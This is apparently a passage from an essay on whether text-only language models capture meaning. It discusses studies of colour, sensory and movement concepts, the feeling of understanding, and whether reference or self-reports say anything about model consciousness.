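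*Language Models and Meaning*, a blog post, objects that the evidence for a model's grasp of these relations comes from languages we already know. We can see that an English summary is good, but someone who had learned only to predict the next word in an unknown language wouldn't know whether they were summarising, greeting someone or agreeing to a contract. The post adds that a model has no way to distinguish a statement that is true by definition, such as "a scalpel is a surgical instrument", from a fact about scalpels, such as "a scalpel is sharp".

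This example is less convincing than it looks. People write about blunt scalpels but hardly ever about scalpels that aren't instruments, so the text does contain a clue to the difference. And a Cherokee speaker could judge a model's summary of a Cherokee story, so if we couldn't, that would only show that we don't know the language.

### Colour, smell and movement

Researchers can test how much of a concept's role survives in text by choosing concepts that people learn largely through their senses. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who compared how similar colour words are in text-trained models with how similar the colours look to people. The two sets of similarities matched to a significant degree, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

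Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then gave models a few examples that paired colour words with numerical codes for the colours. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, could then give codes for some colour words that weren't in the examples. Similarly, an example of "left" in a small grid of symbols helped it with "right". This suggests that the model had already arranged the words in a useful way. The first examples still came from outside the model, as they did when Søgaard matched words with images.

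None of this requires the model to know what red looks like. People blind from birth can know that orange is more like red than like blue, and use colour words correctly in most conversations.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on a much wider range of concepts, covering about 4,442 words. It used two existing collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as how pleasant or exciting their meanings are. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience a concept through each of their senses and by moving different parts of the body.

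The models resembled people most on qualities that have little to do with the senses or movement, less on sensory qualities, and least on movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features, so training on images seems to restore some of what text leaves out. Text may contain little about movement because people have no reason to write it down. For example, a recipe might include the step of peeling an apple but not describe how the wrist moves.

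A poor match doesn't prove that text could never teach these things. The questions and answers were all words or numbers, and a large enough collection of text might contain what a model needs to answer well. Trott argues more generally in *Language models and the ineffable* that any test of a text-only model has to be put into words, and that a model could in principle learn from words any task that can be put into words, so such a test can't measure what language can't express.

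Some languages also leave out more than others. Trott notes that English speakers name colours much more consistently than smells, while speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers, are equally consistent with both. So even without smelling anything, a model trained on a large library of Jahai might learn more about smell than one trained on English.

### What blankness is like

The feeling of understanding can be present or absent independently of the rest of meaning. Someone who repeats "apple" aloud fifty times may start to hear it as noise but still know what an apple is. A Japanese reader who takes 手紙 in a Chinese text for "letter" feels that they understand the word but is wrong. The psychologist William James, whom Trott quotes, described people who inhaled nitrous oxide and felt that they had grasped a profound truth. Any words they remembered for it afterwards turned out to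 be "the veriest nonsense".

Biewald also has an experience when he looks at Cherokee. He sees the shapes, expects them to mean something, and notices that he can't understand them. This makes the example vivid, but anyone who pictures a model in his place has already pictured someone to whom the page looks meaningless. The imagined experience comes from using a person as the example, so it isn't evidence that a model has one.

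A lack of access to meaning is also no evidence that a model experiences nothing. Biewald is fully conscious when he looks at a Cherokee newspaper he cannot read, so someone can be conscious without access to the meaning of a text.

The point holds even if a model's words refer to nothing at all. Newborn babies have no words, and few people doubt that they can feel pain. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a person called Izzy, isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, whose only contact with the world is a screen of text that he controls with his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" They use Izzy to argue that words can refer despite such isolation, but he was presumably conscious before he had any words.

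Reference doesn't imply consciousness either. The name on a road sign refers to a town, although the sign isn't conscious. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise hold that internal states can represent something in a system that isn't conscious.

Some theories connect reference to consciousness. Mandelkern and Linzen mention the possibility that intending requires consciousness. If reference also requires intending, then a system that isn't conscious can't refer. A lack of reference still wouldn't show a lack of consciousness, because a conscious system might fail to refer for another reason, such as belonging to no community of speakers. Another theory might say that consciousness requires a living body. A text-only model would then be unconscious even if every word it produced referred to something.

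A model's own descriptions are of little help in judging whether it experiences anything, because people have written so much about what they feel. Trott describes a medical questionnaire that asks patients to choose among words for pain. "Throbbing", "pulsing" and "beating", for example, together suggest a rhythmic pain. A model could learn from text that these words belong together without ever having been in pain. It could also learn from people's accounts of unreadable scripts to write that it feels blank when faced with a page of Cherokee, whether or not it experienced anything.
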